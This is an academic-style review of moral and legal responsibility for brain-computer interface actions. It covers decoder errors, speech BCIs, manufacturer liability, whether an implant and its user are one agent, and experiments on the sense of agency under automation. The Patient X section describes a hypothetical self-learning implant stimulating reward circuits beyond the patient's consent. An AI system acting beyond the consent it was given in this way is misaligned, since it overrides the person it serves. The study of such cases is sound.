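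Doubt about who gave a command matters most when the act can't be undone. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* considers people who have lost all muscle control and want an assisted death, which usually requires them to take the final step themselves. It argues that if BCI users are liable for what they do to others, they should also be able to take responsibility for what they do to themselves. The argument is consistent, but strict liability only decides who pays, and can't settle whether the patient or the decoder gave the command.

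### Do we need to know what the device decoded?

Several philosophers think this debate asks for too much control, or for the wrong kind of evidence. Grübler (2011) argues in *Beyond the responsibility gap* that the gap seems plausible only because we describe BCI use from the outside, as a chain of causes. Even in simple cases, we hold people responsible without expecting them to control every detail. A skier does not know which muscles contract in a turn, but is still responsible for skiing into someone. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, describe Grübler's alternative as looking beyond the single accident to how a person uses the device. On this view, a skilled user is responsible for managing the device's risks over time.

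Rathkopf (2025), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, argues that we can judge a BCI user without first finding out whether the device decoded the user's intentions correctly. For moral blame, he argues, we should treat a BCI as an ordinary, if complex, tool. When a driver with worn brakes hits someone, we ask what she knew about the brakes and why she drove anyway. We could ask similar questions about Nina and her decoder, and answer most of them without reading her brain signals.

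Steinert and colleagues object that a BCI is an unusual tool. With a hammer, we can find out whether the hand slipped or the head flew off, because the hand's movement is distinct from the hammer's. A BCI user makes no separate movement that we could inspect. This matters most when someone is accused of causing harm deliberately. If Bob wanted to punch Alex, but the arm swung because of an unrelated fault, Bob did not throw the punch. Only evidence about the device could distinguish this from an assault. The tool model is therefore more convincing for judging carelessness than for judging intent.

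Vukov and Rempala (2020), in *BCI-Mediated Action, Blame, and Responsibility*, suggest starting with how much blame would be proportionate, since proportionate blame is easier to judge than control. We can find out whether Nina had training, whether she needed the chair and whether she is sorry. They also think luck can matter. We may blame Nina mildly for spraining a stranger's ankle, but more if the stranger is a professional runner with a big race the next day.

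These facts are easier to establish, but we still have to ask about control. If the chair drove itself into the stranger, Nina deserves no blame for the collision, however carelessly she talks about it afterwards. The method helps us decide how much to blame someone once we have reason to think they did something wrong.

Miller, in *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, is more troubled by the role of luck. Miller imagines two men on top of a skyscraper, each with a business rival named Gary. Both plan to push Gary off on some future occasion, and both would drop the plan moments later in a crisis of conscience. Typical Terry does drop it, and nothing happens. But before BCI-Barry can change his mind, his BCI mistakes the plan for a command to push now, and his prosthetic arms push Gary to his death.

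Barry can't claim that the thought just came to him, because he formed the plan voluntarily. He had also learned in training that a BCI can mistake a plan for a command, although he wasn't thinking of this at the time. He looks liable by the standard of Bublitz and colleagues, because he used a machine that he could foresee might act unpredictably. But Barry differs from Terry only because of a malfunction he didn't control. It seems unfair for people to face more blame and punishment than others because they depend on a BCI.

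Miller resolves the case by distinguishing what a person *could* foresee from what we can *reasonably expect* them to foresee. To prevent such accidents, Barry would have to check every passing plan in case his device misread it. This would be exhausting for anyone, and BCIs are already tiring to use. In focus groups about a brain-controlled speller, participants in four of eight groups worried about mental fatigue, and participants in five said that ordinary household noises would break their concentration. Miller concludes that Barry is not to blame for Gary's death and does not deserve punishment. Barry may still feel what the philosopher Bernard Williams called *agent-regret*, the pain of having caused harm through no fault of one's own.

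Miller argues that we can't expect Barry to watch even for murderous plans, because the list of plans to watch for would soon grow. In another of his examples, a woman plans to submit a fraudulent tax return after answering a text message, and her BCI submits it at once. If users had to monitor every plan to do something wrong, the burden would again be too great. But what we can reasonably expect of people usually depends on how serious the harm would be. We might excuse the woman for not guarding against a premature tax return and still expect Barry to switch off his arms, or step back from the edge, once he starts planning a murder. Miller's argument is strongest for everyday plans that users can't be expected to monitor.

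### When the device speaks

The user of a brain-controlled wheelchair may not care which path it takes across a room, as long as it gets there. Maslen and Rainey argue that this makes choosing the goal the most important kind of control over movement. Automatic help with the rest, such as avoiding obstacles, can even leave users freer to do what they want.

Speech is different because people often start a sentence without knowing how it will end. They may know only that they want to agree or object, and they find the words as they talk. Maslen and Rainey call this having a *hazy intention*. A speech BCI can't take such an intention as a goal and fill in the details, because the speaker is still deciding them. Control over the process therefore matters more than choosing a goal. Maslen and Rainey conclude that developers may have to give up some of the speed that prediction offers so that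 users can shape their own sentences.

Vague intentions also make errors harder to identify. Maslen and Rainey call a device *technically accurate* if each step from brain signal to sound faithfully represents the step before, and *semantically accurate* if it says what the user wanted to say. But if the user had no finished sentence in mind, there may be nothing definite to compare the output with. Predictive text on a phone causes less trouble because the writer sees the suggested words, can reject them and has to press "send". Someone who speaks continuously through a BCI may have no chance to check the words before they are spoken.

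Maslen and Rainey separate *responsibility* for an utterance from *ownership* of it. Responsibility depends on the user's control and on what they could foresee. Ownership depends on whether the user would endorse the content after reflecting on it and knowing that the device had influenced it. They might endorse it because it fits their character and values, or for other reasons they could give.

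In the earlier example, a user tries to say "I can bear it" and her device says "I can't bear it". She set the device talking and knows that it sometimes gets words wrong, so she may be partly responsible for the utterance. But she would reject what it said, so she doesn't own the words. If they hurt someone, she might deserve blame for letting the device speak but not for that particular remark. A person can also own words without being their author, as when a chatbot's draft expresses what the person already thought.

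This test has a weakness that Maslen and Rainey partly recognise. People sometimes learn what they think by hearing themselves say it. If a device suggests a sentence and the user hears it in what seems to be their own voice, they may endorse it for that reason. Knowing that the device has some influence doesn't tell them which words it supplied. Maslen and Rainey say that for important decisions, procedures for checking a user's wishes may need to be stricter than the test.

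In other cases, the device accurately voices a private thought. Rainey (2022), in *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*, imagines someone with a speech BCI sitting through a long conference talk. They think "when will this end?" and the device says it aloud. In one version the thought comes unbidden, and in the other the user thinks it deliberately but means to keep it private. The device works as designed in both, and Rainey considers it unfair to hold the user responsible for the rude remark.

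He concludes that causing a device to speak is not enough to make someone responsible for what it says. Speakers must also be able to prevent an utterance, disown it or explain what they meant. A practical solution is to give users a "first listen", in which they hear each sentence privately and can block it before anyone else hears it. This puts them in a better position to take responsibility for their words. However, Rainey and colleagues, who considered a similar check in 2020, warned that it would probably make speech slower than normal conversation. They thought it even less suitable for a robotic arm, where it would tire the user and prevent quick reactions.

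### Manufacturers and clinicians

Some of the writers covered by *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* would treat unintended actions as a flaw in the device. On this view, the people who designed the device, implanted it or chose its settings could be held responsible, as well as the user.

Cabrera and Carter-Johnson (2021), in *Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks*, examine this question for deep brain stimulation. Their scenarios include unexpected personality changes, a malfunction, a closed-loop system run by AI, and an attacker who hacks the implant. They expect some defendants to blame their implants for their actions. The bodily-movement requirement causes less difficulty here because the patient acts with their own muscles. A court would have to ask whether the movement was voluntary and what the patient's state of mind was, and the device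 may have affected both.

An implant doesn't automatically excuse its user. Rainey discusses the case of a frugal person who suddenly starts gambling after stimulation begins. He cites the philosophers Sharp and Wasserman, who hold that changes to the brain sometimes reduce responsibility, depending partly on the person's history.

In civil law, Cabrera and Carter-Johnson consider strict product liability, professional negligence by clinicians and the patient's own liability. For example, an adaptive stimulator might mistake an electrical artefact for brain activity and raise the stimulation, and a normally cautious patient might then drive recklessly and hit someone. The manufacturer might be liable if its software should have rejected the artefact. The clinician might be negligent if they chose unsuitable thresholds or ignored earlier complaints. The patient might also be liable if they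 had noticed the problem before and drove anyway.

The closed loop makes these claims harder to prove, because no person selected the harmful setting and the device may have used it for only a few seconds. A log could show how strong the stimulation was at the time, but not whether the patient would have driven more carefully without it.

The European Union recently revised its product liability rules to take better account of software. İpek (2026), in *WHO is responsible?*, argues that the new Product Liability Directive is still designed mainly for fairly stable products with identifiable technical defects. AI-driven BCIs may cause harm in ways that don't fit this model. For example, a speech decoder that relies on a language model by design may turn an unusual sentence into a common one even when it works as intended, and it is unclear whether that counts as a defect. Some decoders also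 keep adapting after the sale, so the software that causes the harm may differ from the software the manufacturer tested.

Manufacturers may also escape liability for unknown risks. Parziale, writing about AI in medical devices, points to the "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The first people harmed may therefore receive nothing, so Parziale asks whether strict liability would be better for such products. According to the Comité de Bioética's *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), a joint opinion by three national ethics committees describes liability as a safeguard for the people involved, especially the most vulnerable. With a BCI, the injured bystander and the disabled user may both be vulnerable, which is a good reason not to make either bear the whole cost.

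İpek recommends more transparency, better traceability and insurance to fill the remaining gaps. Insurance can pay an injured person even if nobody can establish fault. Traceability would require a record of each software update or settings change and the person or process that made it. Without that record, an injured person might not be able to show which version of the decoder was running when the arm moved.

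## Are the user and the device one agent or two?

When Nina's wheelchair hits someone, we may not know whether she or the chair started the movement, but we can tell Nina from the chair. It is harder to tell a user from a device in her brain that changes her mood. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a device and its user are one agent or two, where an agent is anything that can act. The answer affects whether the device can wrong its user and whether it makes sense to call her its overseer.

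### Patient X

X is a hypothetical patient with depression and a closed-loop implant that regulates her mood. The implant records her brain activity, and a self-learning algorithm sets the stimulation. Before the operation, X learned that the algorithm would adjust itself over time. She also learned that the stimulation was meant to act on her brain's serotonin system much as her earlier antidepressants had, but in response to her brain's state at each moment.

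Several months later, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and responds in a new way, by stimulating the brain's dopamine reward circuits. X becomes euphoric, as if she had taken a drug. This averts the episode but also makes her impulsive and less able to control herself.

Tesink and colleagues think this could infringe X's rights over her own mind, such as a right to mental integrity. Her agreeing to adaptive stimulation doesn't mean she agreed to whatever the algorithm produces. Similarly, if a surgeon removing an ovarian cyst notices spots that might indicate a disease that isn't life-threatening, the surgeon should get new consent from the patient before operating on those too.

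If someone infringed X's rights, Tesink and colleagues doubt that it was the designer or the doctor, which leaves the device. The designer's control shrank as the algorithm learned. The doctor didn't choose the new stimulation and may have found out about it only afterwards. The doctor can switch the device off, but that doesn't make the doctor the one who acted, just as a nurse who could stop a surgeon isn't the one operating.

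This excuses the designer too quickly. Tesink and colleagues consider requiring the algorithm to consult a doctor before certain actions, but object that waiting for approval could be harmful when an acute episode is starting. A fixed limit on what the algorithm can do would involve no waiting, and clinicians who set up adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease already choose its range in advance. If the designer could have kept the algorithm away from X's reward circuits and didn't, they seem closely involved in what happened to her.

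### Can an implant wrong its user?

Tesink and colleagues use two examples to show that something can interfere with a mind without infringing a right, because only a moral agent can infringe rights. Lightning can trigger an epileptic seizure, and a cat can urinate in a water tank and make whoever drinks from it delirious. Their argument therefore works only if the implant is a moral agent of some kind.

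They assume it is a "minimal" one, relying mainly on the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who define an agent as a system that is autonomous, interactive and adaptive. Such a system is a moral agent if its actions have moral consequences, even if it has no consciousness or any other inner life. They use "autonomous" in the engineer's sense that nobody else is controlling the system.

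Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, came to a similar view of learning implants. They require an autonomous agent to interact with other things, make decisions reliably, originate its own actions and act on its beliefs. Belief is the difficult condition for a machine to meet. They agree that it stretches the word to say a thermostat "believes" the room is too hot, but they find belief more plausible in a system that learns and that its own engineers can't fully predict. They think such a system seems to qualify as a moral agent.

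Many philosophers deny that unpredictability makes the implant a moral agent, because they think moral agency requires consciousness, or at least the ability to reason about right and wrong. Kellmeyer and colleagues themselves point out that engineers decide how much freedom to give the device, and that this "meta-autonomy" may leave the engineers accountable for whatever it does. Unpredictability is also an odd basis for moral agency because it depends on what the engineers know. If they found a way to predict the algorithm, the implant would stop being a moral agent without having changed.

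The cat is also a problem because it appears to meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions. Nobody controls it, it responds to its surroundings, it learns, and it has made someone delirious. If the cat infringed nobody's rights, it is hard to see why the implant did. Tesink and colleagues could reply that a moral agent must be able to follow moral rules, but X's implant probably can't do that either.

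They also give a practical reason for treating the implant as an agent. When no human intention explains a change in stimulation, calling the device the source of the change directs attention to where the decision was made. This is useful to investigators, but it doesn't show that the device did anything wrong, since investigators also look for the source of a fault in a bridge, which can't do wrong.

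Tesink and colleagues deliberately leave responsibility aside. They think a device could infringe a right even if it isn't blameworthy, because infringing a right requires less than deserving blame. An infringement is also a reason to act at once, for example by stopping the stimulation, before anyone has worked out who is responsible. X's case may still leave a responsibility gap, which is a separate problem.

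### Two agents, one agent or a hybrid

If X and her implant are two agents, the implant has something like a belief that stimulation is needed and something like an intention to provide it, and X then acts on the resulting moods. On this view, the implant interferes with her mind much as another person could, and it can infringe her rights if it goes beyond her consent.

The implant may instead be part of X's own agency. Tesink and colleagues consider a device that produces so many of the states behind its user's actions that nobody can separate its contribution from hers. It would then resemble the parts of the brain that process vision, which contribute to her decisions but aren't a separate agent. They cite the philosopher Walter Glannon, who argues that sharing control with a device isn't fundamentally different from sharing it with the unconscious processes of a normal brain.

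But rights against interference protect people only from others. If X and the implant are one agent, there is no one else to have wronged her, and the euphoria infringes her rights no more than an unwanted memory would. X would still have rights against others, so if the manufacturer had sent an update that redirected the stimulation, the company would have interfered with her.

If playing a large causal role in X's mental life made the implant part of her, her complaint against it would weaken as it took over more of that life. We wouldn't excuse a person this way. Someone who gained so much influence over a friend that nobody could tell their thoughts apart would have done something worse than someone who influenced the friend once. This suggests that a large causal role isn't enough to make the implant part of X.

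Tesink and colleagues also discuss hybrid agency, in which X and the implant sometimes act together and sometimes separately, and mention several versions of it. In Sara Goering and colleagues' version, *relational agency*, people generally need others to take up their intentions and help carry them out, and an implant could be another such helper. Christoph Bublitz and colleagues write of "hybrid minds", and Surjo Soekadar and colleagues describe a cognitive system that runs partly on the brain and partly on the AI.

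Acting together usually requires a joint intention, with each side aware of what the other intends, but X has no access to the algorithm's calculations. Tesink and colleagues conclude that whether the euphoria infringed her rights depends on whether she and the implant were acting as one at that moment, which may be impossible to establish. Goering's version gives a clearer answer. X wanted relief from depression and had agreed to one way of getting it. When the device made her euphoric and impulsive, it was no longer helping her do what she intended.

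The number of agents also matters for the doctor. Suppose the doctor sees what is happening to X and leaves the device running. If the device is a separate agent, the doctor is complicit in a wrong that it commits. If it is part of X, there is no such wrong, though the doctor may still have been negligent. (None of this depends on whether the mood feels like X's own. A patient with Parkinson's disease can move better with an implant and still feel alienated from it.)

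### When does a tool become part of a mind?

The most common theory of action holds that an action has to come from the person's own intentions. If this is right, the one-agent view may require the implant to be part of X's mind as well as her agency. Tesink and colleagues leave that question to a long-running philosophical debate that began with a thought experiment about a man and his notebook.

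In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They say that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

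Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person uses as part of the mind. They count Otto's notebook because he rarely acts without consulting it when its contents are relevant, can reach it easily, and trusts it automatically. Each entry is also there because he once accepted it, although Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that this last condition was necessary.

Checking information before relying on it is an important condition for oversight. In the version of the Otto example in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, Otto writes down only what he is certain about. He can safely trust the address in his notebook today because he checked it when he wrote it. A physician who accepts an AI's summary of a patient's record without question trusts it as Otto trusts his notebook, but possibly no one, including her, has checked the summary.

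Gertler points out that Clark and Chalmers make two claims. One is that a tool, such as a calculator someone always carries, can be part of the process of thinking. The other is that a belief can be stored outside the brain, as Otto's is. The physician's AI assistant is more like the calculator, because it works something out for her.

Critics, including Fred Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert, object that Clark and Chalmers confuse affecting a mind with being part of it. A pianist and a piano affect each other many times a second, but the piano doesn't become part of the pianist. By their reasoning, tight coupling between a brain and a notebook or an implant wouldn't by itself make them one mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a more modest view, *embedded cognition*, in which people think with the help of their surroundings, but the surroundings aren't part of the mind.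 In *Where is my mind*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor doubts whether minds have parts at all.

Defenders of the extended mind have changed their case in response to critics. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a "second wave" dropped the requirement that a tool work like the brain. The tool can add something the brain lacks, as long as the thinking would be different without it. This version can include AI systems, which work very differently from human memory. But it does little to answer the critics, because a pianist's playing would also be different without the piano, and that doesn't make the piano part of the pianist's mind.

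*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes that an AI becomes part of a user's mind if the two adapt to each other, the AI does the same job as the mental function it replaces, and each causally affects the other. The paper tries to shift the burden of proof to critics, who must either reject functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, or name something specific that is still missing.

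One possible test of whether something belongs to a person's mind is whether it is open to correction. If the museum moves, Inga changes her mind and Otto crosses out the address, but nothing X learns will change her implant's algorithm. This is a good reason not to count the algorithm's "beliefs" as hers. It is a weaker reason to exclude the implant from her mind altogether, because people can't talk themselves out of many of their moods, and those are still part of their minds.

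### Can a chatbot extend the mind?

Clark returned to the subject in a 2025 article on generative AI. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that he thinks AI systems can, in principle, become parts of an extended mind. He also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that help people decide which thinking to hand over and avoid being harmed by what they hand over.

Those habits may conflict with the original theory. Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, but a sensible person checks a language model's answers, because it can sound just as confident when it is wrong. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Margondai, Rader and colleagues conclude that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended". They prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's account of "AI extenders", which doesn't require automatic trust.

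A defender of Clark could reply that trust can be earned. Someone might check an assistant's answers to one kind of question for a month, find no errors, and then stop checking. The assistant would then be more like Otto's notebook. But automation complacency also begins this way, and last month's answers are weak evidence of how the assistant will handle an unusual case today.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a chatbot that answers questions using passages from 58 of Clark's publications. They concluded that the language model itself did not have an extended mind, partly because a separate app fetched the passages, whereas Otto opens his notebook himself. X's implant also acts without her asking. It could still be part of her mind, since memories often come unasked too. But the difference matters for oversight, because people who ask a question know that they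 are getting an answer and have a chance to doubt it.

### Can people oversee a part of themselves?

An overseer has to notice when a system goes wrong, which means comparing its output with something the system didn't supply. As an assistant becomes more a part of a person, it supplies more of what she would use for the comparison. If X and her implant were one agent, X would oversee the implant as a part of herself, using a mind that this part had already changed. Clark and Chalmers's conditions lead to the same problem. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he trusts it without checking, but an overseer has to check the system.

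People often catch their own mistakes, so oversight may not require a second agent. Someone surprised by the total on a restaurant bill can add it up again. Inga can remember 53rd Street, feel unsure and look at a map. A radiologist can distrust a first impression and come back to the scan later.

Someone who rechecks a sum by adding from the bottom has a second way of reaching the answer, which could give a different result. The subtotals are different, so the second pass is unlikely to repeat the same slip. Asking "am I sure?" is a weaker check because the memory that produced the answer also produces the confidence. Checking therefore needs some independence, which can exist within one person and isn't guaranteed by adding a second party. A physician who knows a case only from an AI's summary has little to check the AI against, even if the two are entirely separate.

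Self-checking also depends on *source monitoring*, psychologists' term for keeping track of where information came from. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, describe it as part of how people judge what to believe. If you remember that a restaurant's owner recommended it, you can discount the recommendation. But the physician who read "no recent travel" in an AI's summary yesterday may remember it today as something the patient said, and then she has no particular reason to doubt it.

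Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a mild case of what they call "midtended" thinking, which is partly intended from within and partly supplied from outside. You are describing a philosopher's writing to colleagues at a conference and can't find the right word. One of them says "abstruse", and you gratefully use it. You can still check the word, because you heard your colleague say it and had a rough idea of what you meant. If an assistant completed the sentence as you were forming it, you might not notice the suggestion.

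Gutoreva and colleagues instead conclude from this closeness that safety should come from "co-regulation", in which the person and the AI constrain each other, rather than from controlling the AI from outside. They argue that AI already shapes what people notice before they begin to deliberate, at a stage that ordinary oversight can't reach.

One proposed measure of how closely the user and the device are coupled is the *mutual information* between their decisions, which is how much you can learn about one decision from the other. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely and the physician always follows the AI. You can then predict her diagnosis from the AI's, so the mutual information is one bit, the maximum. But it is also one bit if she never looks at the AI's answer and both of them are always right, so the measure can't distinguish dependence from independent agreement. A hospital would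 learn more by sometimes having her decide before she sees the AI's suggestion.

Co-regulation can include real oversight only if the person keeps some means of judgment that the AI hasn't shaped. Kellmeyer and colleagues describe a closed-loop device for epilepsy that could show its user her risk of a seizure as a traffic light. If the light turns yellow, she can get off her bicycle. She depends on the device for the warning, but she can still judge for herself what to do. X's implant gave her no warning, and it weakened the self-control she would have needed to respond. Her problem as an overseer would be the same whether we counted her and the implant as one agent or two.

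The person must also still be able to use the second way of judging. Loock's *The Extracted Mind* suggests that advanced tools may take skills out of the mind instead of extending it. If the radiologist lost skills this way, the second look after lunch would be a weaker check.

Most safety rules that require an overseer are meant to require someone other than the decision-maker, so even good self-checking isn't enough. A hospital that wants two readers for each scan wouldn't accept one radiologist looking twice. If a physician and her AI assistant formed a single thinker, the hospital would have one reader, and someone else would have to oversee the pair.

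That other overseer would have to be careful, because correcting the assistant would partly mean correcting the physician. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting a system someone reasons with needs a justification proportionate to what the disruption cuts off, even if the system is only a support and not part of the person's mind. X's doctor would have a strong justification for resetting the implant, but X, still euphoric, might refuse. If she and the implant are one agent, the refusal is hers. If they are two, the doctor has to ask whether she would still refuse without the stimulation, and may have to switch it off to find out.

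## Can people tell how much of an action was their own?

X's doctor could ask her whether the refusal feels like her own, and a court might ask BCI Bob the same about his punch. Their answers would draw on the *sense of agency*, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. This sense is reliable in everyday life, where people who reach for a cup are rarely wrong about who moved the arm. It is much less reliable when a machine shares the action. That makes oversight harder, because someone who can't tell which part of a result came from the machine will struggle to know what to check.

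### Where the feeling comes from

According to the *comparator model*, the sense of agency is a by-product of how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy to predict what the movement will look and feel like. If the result roughly matches the prediction, the person feels that they caused it. A mismatch weakens this feeling, but people can fail to notice a large one. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, describe an experiment in which people steering a cursor with a joystick attributed its movement to someone else once it deviated from their own by more than 50 degrees. In the earlier example of policy blending, the copilot turned the cursor only about 27 degrees away from the user's command, so the user might well have taken the whole movement for their own.

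The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed instead that we infer that we caused an action, much as we infer that one billiard ball moved another. We make this inference when a thought of the action comes shortly before it (*priority*), fits what happens (*consistency*) and is the only obvious cause (*exclusivity*). In an experiment Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published in 1999, a participant and an experimenter's assistant moved a cursor together over a picture of small objects. On some trials the assistant secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants were more inclined to say they had meant to stop there if they had heard the word "swan" a few seconds before the stop rather than half a minute before.

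According to the comparator model, people have information about their actions that onlookers lack, because only their own brains have the copy of the command. On Wegner's account, they are in nearly the same position as an onlooker who knows what they were thinking, and can make the same mistakes.

Limerick and colleagues report that researchers increasingly see this as a false choice. On the *cue integration* view, the brain combines internal cues, such as the comparison with a prediction, and external ones, such as whether the action succeeded. It gives more weight to the more reliable cue. In the usual mathematical version, a cue's weight depends on its variance σ², a measure of how noisy it is:

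felt control = w × internal cue + (1 − w) × external cue

w = (1/σ²internal) / (1/σ²internal + 1/σ²external)

Suppose a cursor hits its target, which is strong evidence that the user was in control (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the internal comparison is evidence that they were not (0.2). If the internal cue has four times the variance of the external one, its weight, w, is 0.2, and felt control is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76. The user feels in control despite contrary evidence from their own motor system. If the external cue had four times the variance of the internal one instead, felt control would be only 0.34.

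### Ratings and intentional binding

The obvious way to measure the sense of agency is to ask participants, after each trial, to rate how much control they had or say whether they caused what happened. But people may rationalise their answers or say what seems socially desirable. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, left such ratings out of their experiment for this reason. People may also confuse doing well with being in control.

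*Intentional binding* is an indirect measure. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Suppose a tone follows a keypress after 250 milliseconds. Someone who pressed the key deliberately might judge the gap to be 200 milliseconds, while someone whose finger twitched because of a magnetic pulse to the brain might judge it to be 280. Participants can read the time of each event from a fast-moving clock, estimate the gap in milliseconds, or hold down a key for as long as the gap seemed to last. They don't have to think about control, so it is harder for them to give the answer that looks good.

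However, researchers disagree about what binding measures. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) review the dispute in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*. Some experiments found binding when one event caused another without any intentional action, and one found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements. Binding may therefore reflect a belief about cause and effect more than a feeling of having acted. Comparing an action with a closely matched event that the participant only watches can help separate the two.

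Binding is also mainly useful for short intervals. Limerick and colleagues report that it breaks down when more than about 650 milliseconds separate a simple keypress from its effect, but one flight-simulator experiment still found it at more than two seconds. It would be hard to apply to a physician who spends ten minutes on a diagnosis.

The two measures often give different results. Many psychologists therefore treat binding as a sign of a basic feeling of having caused something, and ratings as a considered judgement about it. Neither measures how much control the person actually had, which experimenters can know separately because they programmed the machine.

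### When help strengthens the feeling

In 2012 Bruno Berberian and colleagues asked people in a flight simulator to avoid a collision with another plane. Participants had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. The experimenters then automated the choice, the choice and the entry, or the whole procedure, in which case participants only watched. The more steps the computer took over, the less participants felt that they had caused the manoeuvre, and the weaker binding became.

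David Coyle and colleagues found a similar loss in the same year with an ordinary mouse. Participants clicked on targets while software helped move the pointer towards them. Binding persisted with mild help but weakened considerably with more, even though the software was doing what the participants wanted.

Wen and colleagues found the opposite in 2015. Their participants pressed the left and right keys to move a dot into a square as quickly as possible. On some trials the computer secretly ignored any keypress that would have moved the dot away from the square. Participants had less control over the dot on these trials but reported having more. Another team later got the same result with participants who knew the computer was helping.

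Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which help starts to weaken the feeling. Sixty people aged 18 to 31 took part, 30 in each of two experiments. They used a joystick to keep a thin black cursor on the centre of a wide white bar, which moved unpredictably from side to side and kept changing width. Nobody told them that the computer would adjust the cursor. It did so by changing the distance between the cursor and the centre of the bar:

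displayed error = (1 − a) × actual error

Here, *a* is the level of automation. At 33%, the computer removed a third of the participant's error. At 100%, the cursor stayed on the centre whatever the participant did. At negative levels, the computer increased the error.

For the first five seconds of each trial, the cursor was invisible so that participants wouldn't see it start moving before they moved the joystick. They then tracked the bar for 11.6 seconds with the cursor visible. The cursor disappeared if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, which kept them moving it even when it had no effect. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had performed.

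| Level of automation | Error shown when the joystick is 100 pixels off | Rated control, compared with no automation | Rated performance, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −66% | 166 pixels | Lower | Lower |
| −33% | 133 pixels | No clear difference | Lower |
| 33% | 67 pixels | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | 34 pixels | No clear difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | 20, 15 and 10 pixels | No clear difference | Higher |
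| 95% | 5 pixels | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | 0 pixels | Lower | Higher |

Ueda and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency began to decline above 90% automation. More exactly, participants' ratings of their control fell below the level without help at that point. Those ratings were clearly higher than without help only at 33% automation, and they had stopped rising by 66%. Participants rated performance highest under full automation, so they could see how well the cursor was doing but no longer attributed its performance to themselves.

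Cue integration explains this pattern quite well. At 33%, the cursor is close to where participants expect it, and they can't see where the joystick alone would have put it. They learn little from the internal comparison, so they rely on the good result. At 95%, the cursor is so far from where they expect it that they can't miss the difference. Ueda and colleagues predict that the turning point would be even higher on a tanker, because the ship responds so slowly that the person steering can't easily predict what it will do.

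People probably go on feeling in control as long as they keep acting and the results are good, which would resolve the earlier conflict. Participants in Wen's and Ueda's experiments worked the controls throughout, and the help improved what they saw. Berberian's automation took over whole steps, eventually leaving participants with nothing to do.

Coyle's result is harder to explain this way, because his participants also moved the mouse throughout and the help was accurate. However, he measured binding, while Wen and Ueda used ratings. Good results may also affect binding. In another joystick experiment that Limerick and colleagues describe, binding fell as automation increased when participants missed the target, but not in the same way when they hit it.

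Ueda and colleagues suggest that giving operators a little control may be enough to preserve their sense of agency while the machine delivers the best performance. They hope this would help keep operators involved and ready to take over. But the experiment measured how participants felt, not whether they could take over. At 90% automation, someone whose joystick is 100 pixels off sees an error of only 10 pixels and feels about as much in control as with no automation. If the automation fails, the error jumps to 100 pixels. In the paper's recordings from one participant, the joystick strayed further from the target as automation increased.

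### Judging a brain-computer interface by its results

With the UCLA copilot, the user keeps steering and the cursor hits more targets, and both of these sustain the feeling. Ueda's participants could also feel their own movements, but a BCI user moves no muscles and so lacks that information.

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues trained 15 people to move a cursor by imagining clasping their left or right hand. An arrow showed which way to move it. The experimenters delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds, reversed its direction (for eight participants) or moved it at random. After each trial, participants said whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

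The first eight participants answered "yes" on 84% of trials when the cursor followed the decoder normally and on 58% with the longest delay. In the second group, delays of up to a second made no clear difference, although delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds can be enough to weaken the feeling for ordinary movements. When the cursor moved in the wrong direction, participants said yes on only 20% to 34% of trials. The decoder read their brain signals about equally well in all conditions, so the differences came from what participants saw.

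When the decoder misread "left" as "right", reversing the cursor made it go left, as the participant intended. If this happened for enough of a trial, participants tended to feel in control, although the cursor was doing the opposite of what the decoder had read. In every condition, their answers depended on how much of the time the cursor moved in the intended direction. They were as likely to say they felt in control as not when it did so about 62% to 68% of the time. After Evans and colleagues took this into account, the decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation. Even when the cursor moved at random, participants felt in control on 39% of trials on average, with large differences between individuals.

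This may help explain the survey finding, mentioned earlier, that BCI users tend to deny responsibility for actions that fail. A failed action may not feel like theirs, even when the device followed their brain signal correctly.

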